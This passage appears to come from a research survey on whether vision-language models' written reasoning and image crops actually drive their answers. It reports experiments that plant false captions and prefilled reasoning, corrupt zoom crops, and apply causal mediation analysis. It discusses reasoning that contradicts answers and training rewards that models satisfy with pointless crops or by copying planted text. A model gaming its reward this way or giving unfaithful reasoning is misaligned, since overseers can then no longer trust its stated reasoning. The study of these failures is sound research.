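To check whether any extra text would disturb the models, the researchers added the caption "This is an image." Accuracy hardly changed. They also planted true claims, and both true captions and true starts raised accuracy substantially. So the direction of the change follows the meaning of the text. Parcalabescu and Frank's tests lacked this kind of evidence; in them, a paraphrase changed answers about as often as a row of dots did.

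True captions helped less when they came with a disclaimer. The models seem to give less weight to text presented as doubtful, whether or not it is right. That is a sensible response to a user who sounds unsure, but it means that checking captions against the image may explain little of the recovery from false ones.

The conflict might instead confuse the models and force them to guess. Zhao and colleagues added an "I'm not sure" option to every question and told the models to choose it when unsure. On average, the five models chose it 5.0% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 6.1% with a false caption and 4.0% with a false start. Accuracy usually fell slightly when the option was available. The researchers conclude that the text actively misleads the models. These figures support that conclusion, although models trained to commit to an answer may seldom choose such an option anyway. Vision-R1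 chose it less than 1% of the time in every condition except Stop-Think.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Several models still answered many questions correctly when their descriptions began with planted false text. In one case, the question was where some yellow apples were, and the planted text put them at the top. SpaceR went on to describe a picture divided into four boxes with the yellow apples in the top one, and concluded that they were at the top. It then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

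To measure how common this is, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-32B, compare each rationale's conclusion with the final answer. The models least often misled by a false start to their reasoning were also the most likely to give an answer that contradicted their rationale, even with the ordinary prompt. The *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* lists SpaceR, ViGoRL-Spatial and Video-R1 as the more robust models. VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 more often followed the false reasoning to a matching wrong answer.

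The two groups also differ in how predictable their resistance is. The researchers measured how well the probability a model gave to the correct letter under the ordinary prompt predicted which answers would survive a false start. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.945 for SpaceR, 0.883 for Video-R1 and 0.805 for ViGoRL-Spatial, but only 0.637 for Vision-R1 and 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker. So SpaceR mostly kept the answers it had been confident of from the start, regardless of the reasoning that followed. With false captions, the scores were closer together, from 0.635 to 0.732.

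Zhao and colleagues call a reply "faithful" if its reasoning and answer agree in the sense used earlier. Such agreement doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning. A contradiction is more informative, but the reasoning might still have had some influence, for example by making the model less certain.

The automated judge is fairly reliable on this narrower question. The researchers had three people check each of 600 replies from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, and the judge agreed with the majority in 91.8% of cases. It was a little too strict, marking 65.3% of replies as consistent where the human majority marked 70.8%. Under its instructions, the judge also counts a reply with no reasoning as consistent, which inflates the score of a model that skips the reasoning.

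False captions led to fewer contradictions than false starts, but roughly 10–15% of replies still gave the right answer with contradictory reasoning. Models that answered correctly had usually ignored the caption and written their own description of the scene, while those that answered incorrectly had usually accepted the caption and given an answer that agreed with their reasoning.

### Closed models and false premises

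Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four lost less accuracy than the open models, and their reasoning agreed with their answers much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on every benchmark. With a disclaimer, accuracy often returned to nearly normal.

However, the Wrong-Think comparison isn't quite fair. The researchers couldn't prefill the closed models' reasoning, so they put the false start in the prompt and firmly instructed the models to continue from it. The models usually did, but the false text still reached them as part of a user's request. They also occasionally refused or returned nothing, and the reported accuracy excludes those cases.

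Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected one false caption but answered according to another. The first picture was captioned as showing two cats. The model recognized that the second cat was a reflection, dismissed the user's statement as potentially misleading, and correctly answered one. The other picture showed four bananas but was captioned as having none. The model counted all four and noted the contradiction, but treated the user's statement as a premise of the puzzle and answered zero.

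The model perceived the image correctly, but the benchmark counts its banana answer as wrong. The user's intent was unclear, and the model treated the question as a test of following instructions. A drop in accuracy after a false caption will include some cases like this and others in which the caption changes what the model reports seeing. In a third example, a closed model called a cooler a "bucket" to make the picture fit the caption.

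### Training on planted text

The weakness might reflect a lack of training, so Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions, and in some runs another 2,100 geometry problems. The model received the full reward for a correct answer in the right format and a tenth of that for the format alone. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

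In one set of runs, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with planted text, split equally between true captions, false captions, true starts and false starts. The true ones were there to stop the model from learning that planted text is always wrong.

This training worked well against false captions, bringing accuracy close to its normal level. The model often learned to write a new description of the scene before reasoning about it. The training helped less against false starts, even though the model had been trained on both. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have a strong tendency to continue a line of reasoning, but treat a caption as side information that is easier to discard. MIRA, another training method, also uses false starts.

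The model became more accurate over the course of training, but its answers matched its reasoning less often. The decline in agreement occurred with or without the planted text, and even on ordinary prompts.

Rewarding a correct answer only if Qwen3 also judged it consistent with the reasoning kept answers and reasoning in agreement, but it made the model more inclined to follow misleading text. Combining this reward with planted text made training unstable, and in some runs the model's output collapsed. In one test, the model had to name the food between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The caption falsely described this food as celery sticks. The model trained with planted text alone described the picture and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both planted text and the consistency reward copied the caption and answered "celery sticks".

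The researchers attribute this to training that rewards copying. When the planted text is true, a model that repeats it gives a correct, self-consistent answer, so it earns the full reward without looking at the image. They don't rule out the approach, but say it probably needs a model that can already tell good text from bad. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between training mixtures, so small differences here don't mean much.

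### Irrelevant captions and tailored lies

Text can mislead a model without being false. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to measure how often an irrelevant caption turns a right answer into a wrong one, which they call distraction. For the image questions, they kept only those that a strong model could answer from the image but not from the caption.

The test uses only questions that a model answers correctly from the image alone, and measures the share of those answers that become wrong when the caption is added. Across seven open models, this share ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It was lower for models that were better at reading the images.

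LLaVA-1.5-7B also appears in the snowballing study, where it lost 81% of its right answers. That study used different questions and put the text in the model's own earlier reply, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is so large that the contradiction probably accounts for most of it.

Part of the distraction comes from adding any text at all, regardless of its meaning. On average, the true caption of the image flipped 7.8% of answers, a caption from another image 5.8%, the same words in random order 5.6%, and bland filler of the same length 3.6%. Content matters, since the true caption did the most harm in all seven models, but filler still flipped nearly half as many answers. An experimenter who adds a caption and counts changed answers should subtract a similar filler baseline before attributing the rest to the description.

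A person also wrote 125 harder items whose captions mention the wrong options without answering the question. One caption lists the hats in a shop as white, blue, green, beige and black, and the question asks which colour only one hat has. The answer is red, which the caption leaves out. On the image questions in this set, the open models lost 27.4% of their right answers on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 11.7%. There were only 63 image questions, so Gemini lost about five answers and Claude about seven.

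The dataset's false captions appear only in training. Given each image, Gemini 3 Flash picked the wrong option that was easiest to confuse with the right one and described the scene as if that option were true, keeping every other detail accurate. These captions are more carefully constructed than a template filled with a random wrong option. A model that sees the image has to check the one detail in question to detect the error, because the rest of the caption is accurate.

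Zhou and colleagues trained each of the seven models on image questions. Half the time the caption was missing, and otherwise it was false about as often as it was true. They then applied half of the resulting weight change to the model. Distraction fell by 51% on held-out questions of the same kind, by 47% on the hand-written set, and by 29% on questions from other benchmarks. Average accuracy on general tests hardly changed.

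These reductions are for irrelevant captions. Zhou and colleagues didn't test how often the tailored false captions misled the models, before or after training, and they list misleading context among the topics their study doesn't cover. Their dataset still offers a good method for writing false descriptions.

Two simpler remedies failed. Telling the models that the caption might be irrelevant slightly increased distraction on two of the three question sets. Asking them to reason step by step increased it on all three, from 7.6% to 12.0% on the main one. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered these models' accuracy on general tests by 1.5 points, so although it may give a caption more chances to interfere, the caption may not have caused every extra error.

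### A user's claim or the model's own

The earlier caution about supplied captions applies to much of this evidence. People often know things about their pictures that the pictures don't show, so a model may defer to a user's caption even after looking at the picture. The banana reply is an extreme case, since the model counted the bananas correctly and deferred anyway.

The experiments differ in how close they come to a description that the model wrote itself.

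| Experiment | Who wrote the false text | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Snowballing, pilot | The tested model | The model's earlier reply |
| Snowballing, main test | ChatGPT | The model's earlier reply |
| Wrong-Caption | A template, or another model | The user's message |
| Wrong-Think, open models | A template, or another model | The start of the model's current reply |
| Wrong-Think, closed models | A template, or another model | The user's message, with an instruction to continue from it |

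Only the pilot used claims that came from the tested model. Its results suggest that models follow their own mistakes, but it has a selection problem. A model tends to make mistakes on images it finds hard to read, so the image may give it little evidence against the text. Zhong and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions the model could answer correctly in a fresh conversation, but a model can get a question right and still be close to getting it wrong.

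A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues compares the two positions most directly. Models read a phrase describing an object and draw a box around that object. The researchers planted a false location either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reasoning. They measured how much the overlap between the model's box and the correct one shrank, and how often the box moved in the false direction.

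| Model | Overlap lost, text in the user's message | Overlap lost, text in the reply | Boxes moved the false way, user's message | Boxes moved the false way, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% | 31% | 40% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% | 57% | 45% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% | 32% | 33% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% | 70% | 40% |

A false description did more harm to VLAA-Thinker and SpaceR when it was in the reply, and more harm to Video-R1 when it was in the user's message. Its position made little difference to Vision-R1. These results give no general rule for predicting how a model treats its own words from how it treats supplied captions. A model that is little affected by a false caption may still be easily misled by false text in its own reply, as VLAA-Thinker was.

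In the last two columns, SpaceR's boxes lost most of their overlap after a false start, but fewer than half moved in the direction the text suggested, a share that random movement could produce. The false start may have disrupted SpaceR's ability to draw boxes at all, rather than leading it to follow the text. Video-R1's 70% is much better evidence that a model followed the claim.

The wording also differed between the two positions. The user's message said only that the image featured an object on, say, the left, which could be true of some other object. The planted reasoning said that the model should focus on the object on the left. This stronger wording may account for some of the difference between the columns.

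Planted text is not quite the model's own description, even when it appears in the model's reply. The planted sentences follow a fixed pattern that the model might never produce, and they state the wrong answer outright, so the model can copy it. A closer test would use false claims that models make unprompted, as Zhang did with open models, and would remove any sentence that reveals the answer.

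## Corrupting the words and the image crops separately

Some VLMs include images as well as words in their reasoning. A model might write that it needs a closer look at a cart, give the coordinates of a box, and call a tool that crops and enlarges that part of the image. The crop is added to the context, and the model continues reasoning. An experimenter can corrupt either the words or the crops while leaving the other unchanged, and compare the effects on the model's answers.

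### A mistake in the words or a crop of the wrong place

Liu and colleagues made this comparison on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two open 7-billion-parameter models that learned to zoom through reinforcement learning. They define the Textual Effect and Visual Effect mentioned earlier as:

Textual Effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

Visual Effect = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T]

T is the text of the reasoning, V is the set of crops, and A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average over all questions, and "do" marks the part the experimenter replaced. A negative number means the corruption lowered accuracy.

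GPT-4o corrupted the text by inserting one mistake into the reasoning. The mistake had to match one of the wrong answer options, and GPT-4o had to change every mention to fit it. If the question is about the colour of a green cart and "black" is an option, the edited reasoning might call the cart black throughout. A program corrupted each image crop by moving and rescaling its box at random until it barely overlapped the original.

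The questions came from V\*-Bench, which covers small objects in large photographs, and HR-Bench, which uses 4K and 8K images. Runs in which the model didn't zoom were left out.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, nothing changed | Textual Effect (points) | Visual Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V\*-Bench | 89.0% | −13.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | 76.3% | −13.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.8% | −9.0 | +0.1 |
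| Pixel-Reasoner, V\*-Bench | 87.4% | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | 76.1% | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.7% | −3.2 | −0.6 |

All six textual effects are statistically significant, and none of the visual effects is. On V\*-Bench, which has only 191 questions, the visual effects amount to two or three answers. Replacing the crops with random noise or masking the relevant object inside them made just as little difference. Answers that flipped in opposite directions could cancel out in the accuracy figures, so Liu and colleagues also counted all the flips and found that corrupting the text caused more of them than corrupting the crops.

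The paper concludes that these models largely ignore their crops and reason from the text. But most right answers also stayed right when the text was false. DeepEyes was still about 76% accurate on V\*-Bench after its reasoning was changed to support a wrong option. So the text affected the answers more than the crops did, but the models didn't simply copy their answers from the text.

### What the training rewarded

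Liu and colleagues blame the reward used in training, which encouraged the models to include crops regardless of what the crops showed. A model could earn the reward by zooming in anywhere and then working out the answer in words, especially on easy questions that need no zoom.

GPT-4o judged the quality of the crops. A crop is relevant if it supports the model's answer, and sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crop alone. On V\*-Bench, 50% of DeepEyes's runs had relevant crops and 59% had sufficient ones. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figures were 26% and 41%. People who checked the same runs agreed with GPT-4o about 90% of the time. Since both models answered nearly 90% of these questions correctly, many of their right answers probably came from somewhere other than the crop.

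Their remedy adds a term to the reward:

Reward = accuracy + format + 0.5 × sufficiency × minimality

Sufficiency is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Minimality compares the average amount of the image cropped across several attempts at the same question with the amount cropped in this attempt, so smaller crops score higher. It is included because without it, the model learned to "crop" the entire image, usually twice.

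Training runs from the same starting model give the explanation some support. With a reward for accuracy and format only, 29% of runs on V\*-Bench had sufficient crops. The share was 8% with Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which adds a bonus for zooming, and 76% with the new reward. The reward therefore affected the quality of the crops. The researchers didn't measure the textual and visual effects for the comparison runs, so these results don't establish whether the old reward taught models to ignore the crops.

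The retrained model depended more on its crops. Its visual effect on V\*-Bench was −3.7 points, compared with −1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, and this time the result was significant. But its textual effect also grew, from −8.2 to −17.8 points, so the words still mattered about five times as much. On HR-Bench the textual effect grew to about −17 or −18 points, while the average visual effects stayed below two points and were not significant. The training improved the crops and made the model somewhat more accurate, but it did not make the text any less dominant on this measure.

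### Wrong crops while the model is still reasoning

Holding the text fixed creates a problem when the text comes after a crop. Suppose a model zooms in on a glove and writes that the material looks like rubber. If the experimenter then swaps the crop but keeps that sentence, the context still contains information from the real crop. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) rejected this kind of replay for that reason in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. They swapped every crop as soon as the model requested it and let the model write the rest of its reasoning in response.

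They tested six open models on five benchmarks. Each replacement was a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image. For comparison, they also ran the models with the zoom tool switched off, which still allowed them to reason in writing. These are the accuracies on V\*-Bench:

| Model | No zoom tool | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | not tested |
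| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | not tested |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

The DeepEyes result agrees with Liu and colleagues', and random crops barely affected the model on the other four benchmarks either. We can learn little from Thyme's result, because Thyme zoomed only about once every ten questions on V\*-Bench, so there was seldom a crop to corrupt. Pixel-Reasoner lost two points on V\*-Bench but 15 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a benchmark of complex real-world scenes.

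The other three models' accuracy fell sharply. They often detected that the crop didn't match their request and tried again. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 zooms per question to 9.1. Many runs reached the limit of 12 zooms without an answer and were counted as wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and made the models answer at the limit. The two Qwen models recovered much of their accuracy, but all three models remained well below their accuracy with real crops.

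The researchers see the remaining drop as a sign that useful visual evidence was lost, though they allow that other reactions may have contributed. Lost evidence can't fully explain the drop, because the original image was still in the context and both models scored higher without any zooming. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84% without zooming and 73% after random crops and a forced answer, while Mini-o3 scored 82% and 37%. The irrelevant crops, or the long string of failed zooms that followed them, must also have lowered the scores.

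An obviously broken crop could do less damage than a plausible one. When the crops were solid black, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 62%, twice its accuracy with random crops. In one run it treated the black patch as a display fault, went back to the original image and correctly identified the glove as rubber. DeepEyes also answered "rubber" when its crop was pure noise, but it never mentioned the noise. It had guessed rubber before zooming, and afterwards it wrote that the glove "is indeed" flexible and smooth.

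### One crop at a time

Wang and colleagues also measured what a single crop adds by stopping the run just after the crop appears and reading the probabilities of the option letters at that point.

Gap = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

Visual Evidence Gain = gap after the real crop − gap after a random crop

The text is identical in both cases and ends before the crop, so it can't describe what the crop shows. The model also can't start zooming again.

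On V\*-Bench, the average gain was 0.05 for DeepEyes, 0.06 for Mini-o3 and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. DeepEyes's gap grew by 0.41 after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one. Most of that increase therefore did not depend on what was in the crop, and may have come from the words of the zoom request.

In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's zooms, the gap was already above 0.95 before the zoom, so the model had settled on the right answer and the crop added almost nothing. In the remaining zooms, the average gain was 0.55, so the content of the crop mattered a great deal. DeepEyes's gain was only 0.10 even when it hadn't yet settled on an answer. A small average effect can therefore mean that a model makes little use of its crops, or that it often zooms when it doesn't need to.

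Like Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is a reward based only on the final answer, because a useful zoom and a pointless one then earn the same reward. They present this as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

### Intermediate images that contradict the original

A crop from the wrong place is usually irrelevant to the question, but a wrong image can also point to a different answer. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests such misleading images on GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B. The model asks for an edit to the picture, such as highlighting an object or drawing a line, and a separate image editor makes the edit and returns the result. In the corrupted condition, the editor also changes something that matters for the answer, but the picture still looks natural and the model isn't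 told about the change.

The 1,200 problems cover diagrams and puzzles, computer-generated 3D scenes, and real-world scenes. The researchers had removed any problem that a model could usually solve from a caption alone.

| Model | All problems, normal edits | All problems, corrupted edits | 3D scenes, normal edits | 3D scenes, corrupted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
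| o3 | 43.8% | 39.3% | 67.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.2% | 53.9% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.7% | 34.8% | 57.0% | 40.0% |

Nearly all of the average drop comes from the 3D scenes, where the models had to find objects and work out how they were related. In one case, false markings changed a count from two to five. Accuracy on the other two groups changed by less than half a point, averaged over the four models. That small change resembles Liu and colleagues' result, but the drop on the 3D scenes clearly differs from it.

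The drop in 3D scenes was also larger when the model appeared to use the edited picture. A judge model scored how much the model used the returned picture in each normal run. Corruption caused a drop of 15.5 points where that score was highest and 3.5 points where it was zero.

Models can depend on an image without benefiting from it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B were less accurate overall with correctly requested edits than when they reasoned in words alone, and corrupting those edits lowered their accuracy further.

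Only 68 of the 120 corrupted pictures that people checked met all five quality criteria, such as changing the relevant content in a wrong direction and leaving the rest alone. On those 68, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 33.8%, a difference of six answers. The normal edits were often flawed too, scoring only about 0.6 out of 1 for how well they carried out the request. Both problems probably make the measured effect smaller than it would be with clean edits.

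Yan and colleagues also report that corruption changed between 33% and 54% of answers, depending on the model. These figures are hard to interpret because the models wrote new reasoning in each condition, and the researchers didn't measure how many answers change between two identical runs. They also didn't run a control in which the editor alters only unimportant details, although their software supported it, so some of the damage might come from the strangeness of the edits rather than their relevance to the question.

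### A crop repeats, while a false sentence contradicts

Liu and colleagues' two corruptions aren't equivalent, so their results don't by themselves show that the answer depends on the text and hardly on the crops. A crop shows part of an image that the model already has, so the original image still contains the evidence when the crop is replaced with another part. The false sentence adds a new claim that supports a wrong option. Even a model that weighed words and images equally could lose more accuracy from the false sentence.

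In Wang and colleagues' tests on V\*-Bench, real crops added nothing to DeepEyes's accuracy and 3.6 points to Pixel-Reasoner's, compared with runs without a zoom tool. If a wrong crop only removes the benefit of the right one, we should expect a visual effect close to zero. Pixel-Reasoner's change of −1.6 points in Liu and colleagues' study could even be a sizeable part of what its crops contributed. A false sentence, by contrast, can in principle make a model get wrong every question it would otherwise answer correctly. Noise and masks don't correct this imbalance, since they too remove evidence without contradicting the original image.

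Repeated pixels can still be useful. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, studied questions that three open VLMs got wrong from the whole image but right after zooming in on the correct region. VLMs often shrink an image before encoding it, so a zoom may supply detail that the model never received. It also spreads the region over more visual tokens. To separate these two effects, the researchers cropped the region from the shrunken image and enlarged it, which adds tokens but no new detail.

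Even when the first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, this fixed 47–73% of the errors, compared with 1–3% for a random region treated the same way. Giving the model a second copy of the visual tokens it already had for the region fixed only 4–19%. So a crop can repeat information already in the context and still change the answer, because it puts that information in a form the model can use. These questions were selected because a zoom helped, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. But they show that overlap between the crop and the original image isn't enough to explain a small visual effect, so the experimenter has to check whether the model needed the crop.

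*When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) describes such a check. It compares three continuations from the moment just before a zoom, in which the model answers at once, receives the real crop, or receives random patches of the same size. The decision value is the real crop's advantage over answering at once, and the evidence value is its advantage over random patches. If both are near zero, the crop probably wasn't needed. If only the evidence value is near zero, something about zooming helped, but the particular pixels didn't.

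Another control tests whether an extra image is harmful in itself. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B writes a hint describing a picture that would help, and an image generator draws that picture from the original. The researchers kept the hint fixed and varied only the added picture. Accuracy on V\*-Bench was 60.2% with no added picture, 58.6% with a second copy of the original and 49.7% with the generated picture. The second copy had little effect, so most of the drop with the generated picture came from the redrawing.

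Generated pictures often lost or altered the object the question was about. In one example, a small blue stool became a large white one. For 43 questions where the hint asked for a crop or a zoom, Yu and colleagues also cropped the region from the original image. Accuracy was 72% with the real crop and 51% with the generated version, so the content of the picture affected the answers even when the request was the same. On two other benchmarks, the generated pictures made no clear difference.

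These results suggest that part of the difference between words and images comes from whether a test removes evidence or contradicts it. Text also looked unimportant in the Stop-Think test, which only removed it, and intermediate images changed answers when they contained false content, as in the 3D scenes and the redrawn photographs.

None of this shows that words and images have equal influence. A fair comparison would put the same false content into both. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) comes close by giving models the same conflicting passage, supplied by the experimenter, either as text or as a picture of that text. Models used the passage differently depending on its form, even though Qwen2.5-VL-7B could transcribe the pictures almost perfectly. The equivalent test for a model's own reasoning would compare the sentence "The cart is black" with a crop edited to show a black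 cart, while the original image still shows a green one.

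## How much of the image's influence passes through the text

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes any effect of that aspirin. Its direct effect is what remains when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For a VLM, the image is the cause, the generated description is the mediator, and the answer is the outcome.

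### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let v be the original image and v′ the changed one. The model writes description d for v and description d′ for v′. For an answer y:

Total effect = P(y | v′, d′) − P(y | v, d)

Natural direct effect = P(y | v′, d) − P(y | v, d)

Natural indirect effect = P(y | v, d′) − P(y | v, d)

The total effect is measured with the new image and the description the model writes for it. The direct effect is measured with the new image and the old description, and the indirect effect with the old image and the description the model would have written for the new one.

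This example uses the invented cup table from the start and assumes that the model always names the cup's colour correctly in its description. Changing the cup from red to blue lowers the probability of the answer "red" from 95% to 4%, a total effect of −91 points. If only the image changes, the probability falls to 88%, a direct effect of −7 points. If only the description changes, it falls to 20%, an indirect effect of −75 points. The direct and indirect effects are the earlier image and text effects with their signs reversed.

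The word "natural" means that d′ has to be the model's own description of the other image. Suppose the model wrote "The cup is red" for half of all blue cups. Planting "The cup is blue" would still cause a 75-point drop, but the indirect effect would be only −37.5 points, because half the time the description wouldn't change. Planting a false description tests how the text affects the answer, but it can't measure how much of the image's influence passes through the text, because that also depends on how the image affects the text.

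Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because, as Pearl explains, researchers would need to know how much aspirin the same patient takes both with and without the drug. They are easy to measure in a VLM because an experimenter can run the model on both images and then combine either image with either description. If the descriptions vary from run to run, the experimenter can average over many of them. When the image changes but the description stays fixed, the model recomputes its internal states at the description's words, and those states can pick up information from the new image. This influence counts as direct, even though it passes through the text positions.

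### The interaction and the starting image

The direct and indirect effects add up to −82 points, not −91. The missing −9 is the interaction, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the mediated interaction:

Interaction = P(y | v′, d′) − P(y | v′, d) − P(y | v, d′) + P(y | v, d) = 4 − 88 − 20 + 95 = −9

It arises because changing the image causes a 16-point drop when the text says blue, but only a 7-point drop when the text says red. The red text partly preserves the answer "red" when the image changes. The extra 9 points appear only when both the image and the text change, so they can't be attributed to either route alone.

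The split also depends on which image comes first:

| Effect on the answer "red" | From red cup to blue | From blue cup to red |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −91 | +91 |
| Direct | −7 | +16 |
| Indirect | −75 | +84 |
| Interaction | −9 | −9 |

The indirect effect is 82% of the total in one direction and 92% in the other, although both columns come from the same four cells. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, here −75 − 16 = −91. In a linear system, reversing the change only flips the sign, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but a model's answer probabilities needn't behave that way. A researcher who calculated the indirect effect in the red-to-blue column by subtracting the direct effect from the total would get 84 points instead of 75.

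The direct and indirect effects can both be zero even when the total effect is large. For example, a model might answer "red" whenever either the image or the text shows red. Starting from a red cup, changing only one of them to blue leaves the answer the same, but changing both changes it. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical counterpart, a drug that works only in combination with the proteins it activates. So an indirect effect near zero doesn't show that the text has no influence, because the image may be enough to support the same answer. Starting from a blue cup would reveal the text's influence, because changing either the image or the text to red would then produce the answer "red".

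### An influence the text never names

Wang and colleagues present their Visual Evidence Gain as an estimate of a natural indirect effect, but their mediator is a returned crop. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) measured direct and indirect effects with written reasoning as the mediator, on questions without images. The cause was a hint added to a multiple-choice question, always pointing to an option the model hadn't originally chosen. One such hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that option.

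They measured the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the rationale the model had written without it, and the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the rationale the model had written with it. They used rationales that didn't mention the hint and recorded the probability of the hinted option.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three smaller models on all three question sets. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the rationale, even though the hint wasn't mentioned there. In one example, the hint led a model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear, which made the hinted answer seem reasonable.

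Which effect was larger depended on the type of hint. The direct effect was usually larger when the prompt's metadata gave away the answer. The indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. In Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the reasoning it prompted made the hinted option less likely. The automated judge missed many mentions of the hint, but when Zaman and Srivastava repeated their other tests on rationales containing none of the hint's words, the results hardly changed.

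A description could carry an image's influence without stating the detail being tested. For example, a model might call a cup a "Christmas mug" without mentioning its colour, and that phrase could make the answer "red" more likely. Editing only the colour words would miss this influence, but replacing the whole description with the one the model wrote for the other image would capture it.

### Removing and blocking visual thoughts

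Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual Thoughts* that image information reaches the answer mainly through "visual thoughts", their term for intermediate reasoning steps that convey what is in the image, whether as a caption, a structured list of objects or an additional picture. They compare these steps to a computer's cache, which keeps useful data nearby so the computer doesn't have to fetch it again.

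In their main removal test, they took rationales that mixed words and pictures and replaced each picture with either an empty placeholder or a caption written by GPT-4o. With placeholders, accuracy was lower than with no rationale at all. Captions gave higher accuracy than placeholders, and the original pictures gave the highest, so written descriptions could supply some of what the pictures had contributed. But these rationales came with the test materials rather than from the tested model. Reasoning that refers to a missing picture may also be confusing in itself, which could explain why placeholders gave worse results than no rationale.

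A further comparison involves the models' own descriptions. In one condition, a model wrote a caption and then reasoned from it. In the other, its instructions told it to reason step by step but to avoid visual descriptions. Average accuracy over nine tasks was higher with the caption in all four models:

| Model | Told to avoid descriptions | Caption first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.4% | 38.6% |
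| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 56.8% | 61.6% |

The captions probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The model got an extra round of writing in the caption condition, and the ban on descriptions may have made the other condition unusually hard.

Cheng and colleagues also blocked connections inside LLaVA-1.5-7B as it answered a school-science question that it got right only with a visual thought in its context. Blocking information flow between the question and the visual thought before layer 19 made the model get the answer wrong, while blocking the flow from the image had no effect. We'd expect this if the model were using the text in place of the image, but this is a single example, and one where the model already needed the visual thought to answer correctly.

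They then estimated how important each connection was from its attention weight and how sensitive the model's error was to that weight. Connections from visual thoughts to later reasoning scored much higher than connections from the image. They conclude that nearly all the image's information passes through visual thoughts. That claims more than the evidence shows, because these scores don't come from changing something and checking whether the answer changes.

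One of their results also fits poorly with that conclusion. People rated 100 examples for how well the visual thought matched the image and how clearly it expressed the logic the question needed. Accuracy correlated strongly with clarity (above 0.8) but hardly at all with the match to the image (below 0.15). Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that visual thoughts are condensed notes rather than copies. But the lowest match rating was for visual thoughts that misrepresented the image, and such errors should lower accuracy if the answers depend on the visual thoughts for their facts. The rating scale may have been too coarse to detect this effect.

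### Latent tokens and their written replacements

Some VLMs do part of their reasoning in vectors that people can't read. Ordinarily, a model turns its last internal state into a word and takes that word as its next input. In latent visual reasoning, it skips the word for a few steps and feeds the state itself back in. These states are called latent visual tokens, and training pushes them to resemble the features of a helper image, such as a crop.

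In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's input affects its latent tokens and whether those tokens affect its answer. The latent tokens were nearly alike across 100 questions from different tasks, so they held little information about the particular image. When the researchers replaced all the latent tokens of a model called Monet with the same vector, its accuracy changed by a point or less.

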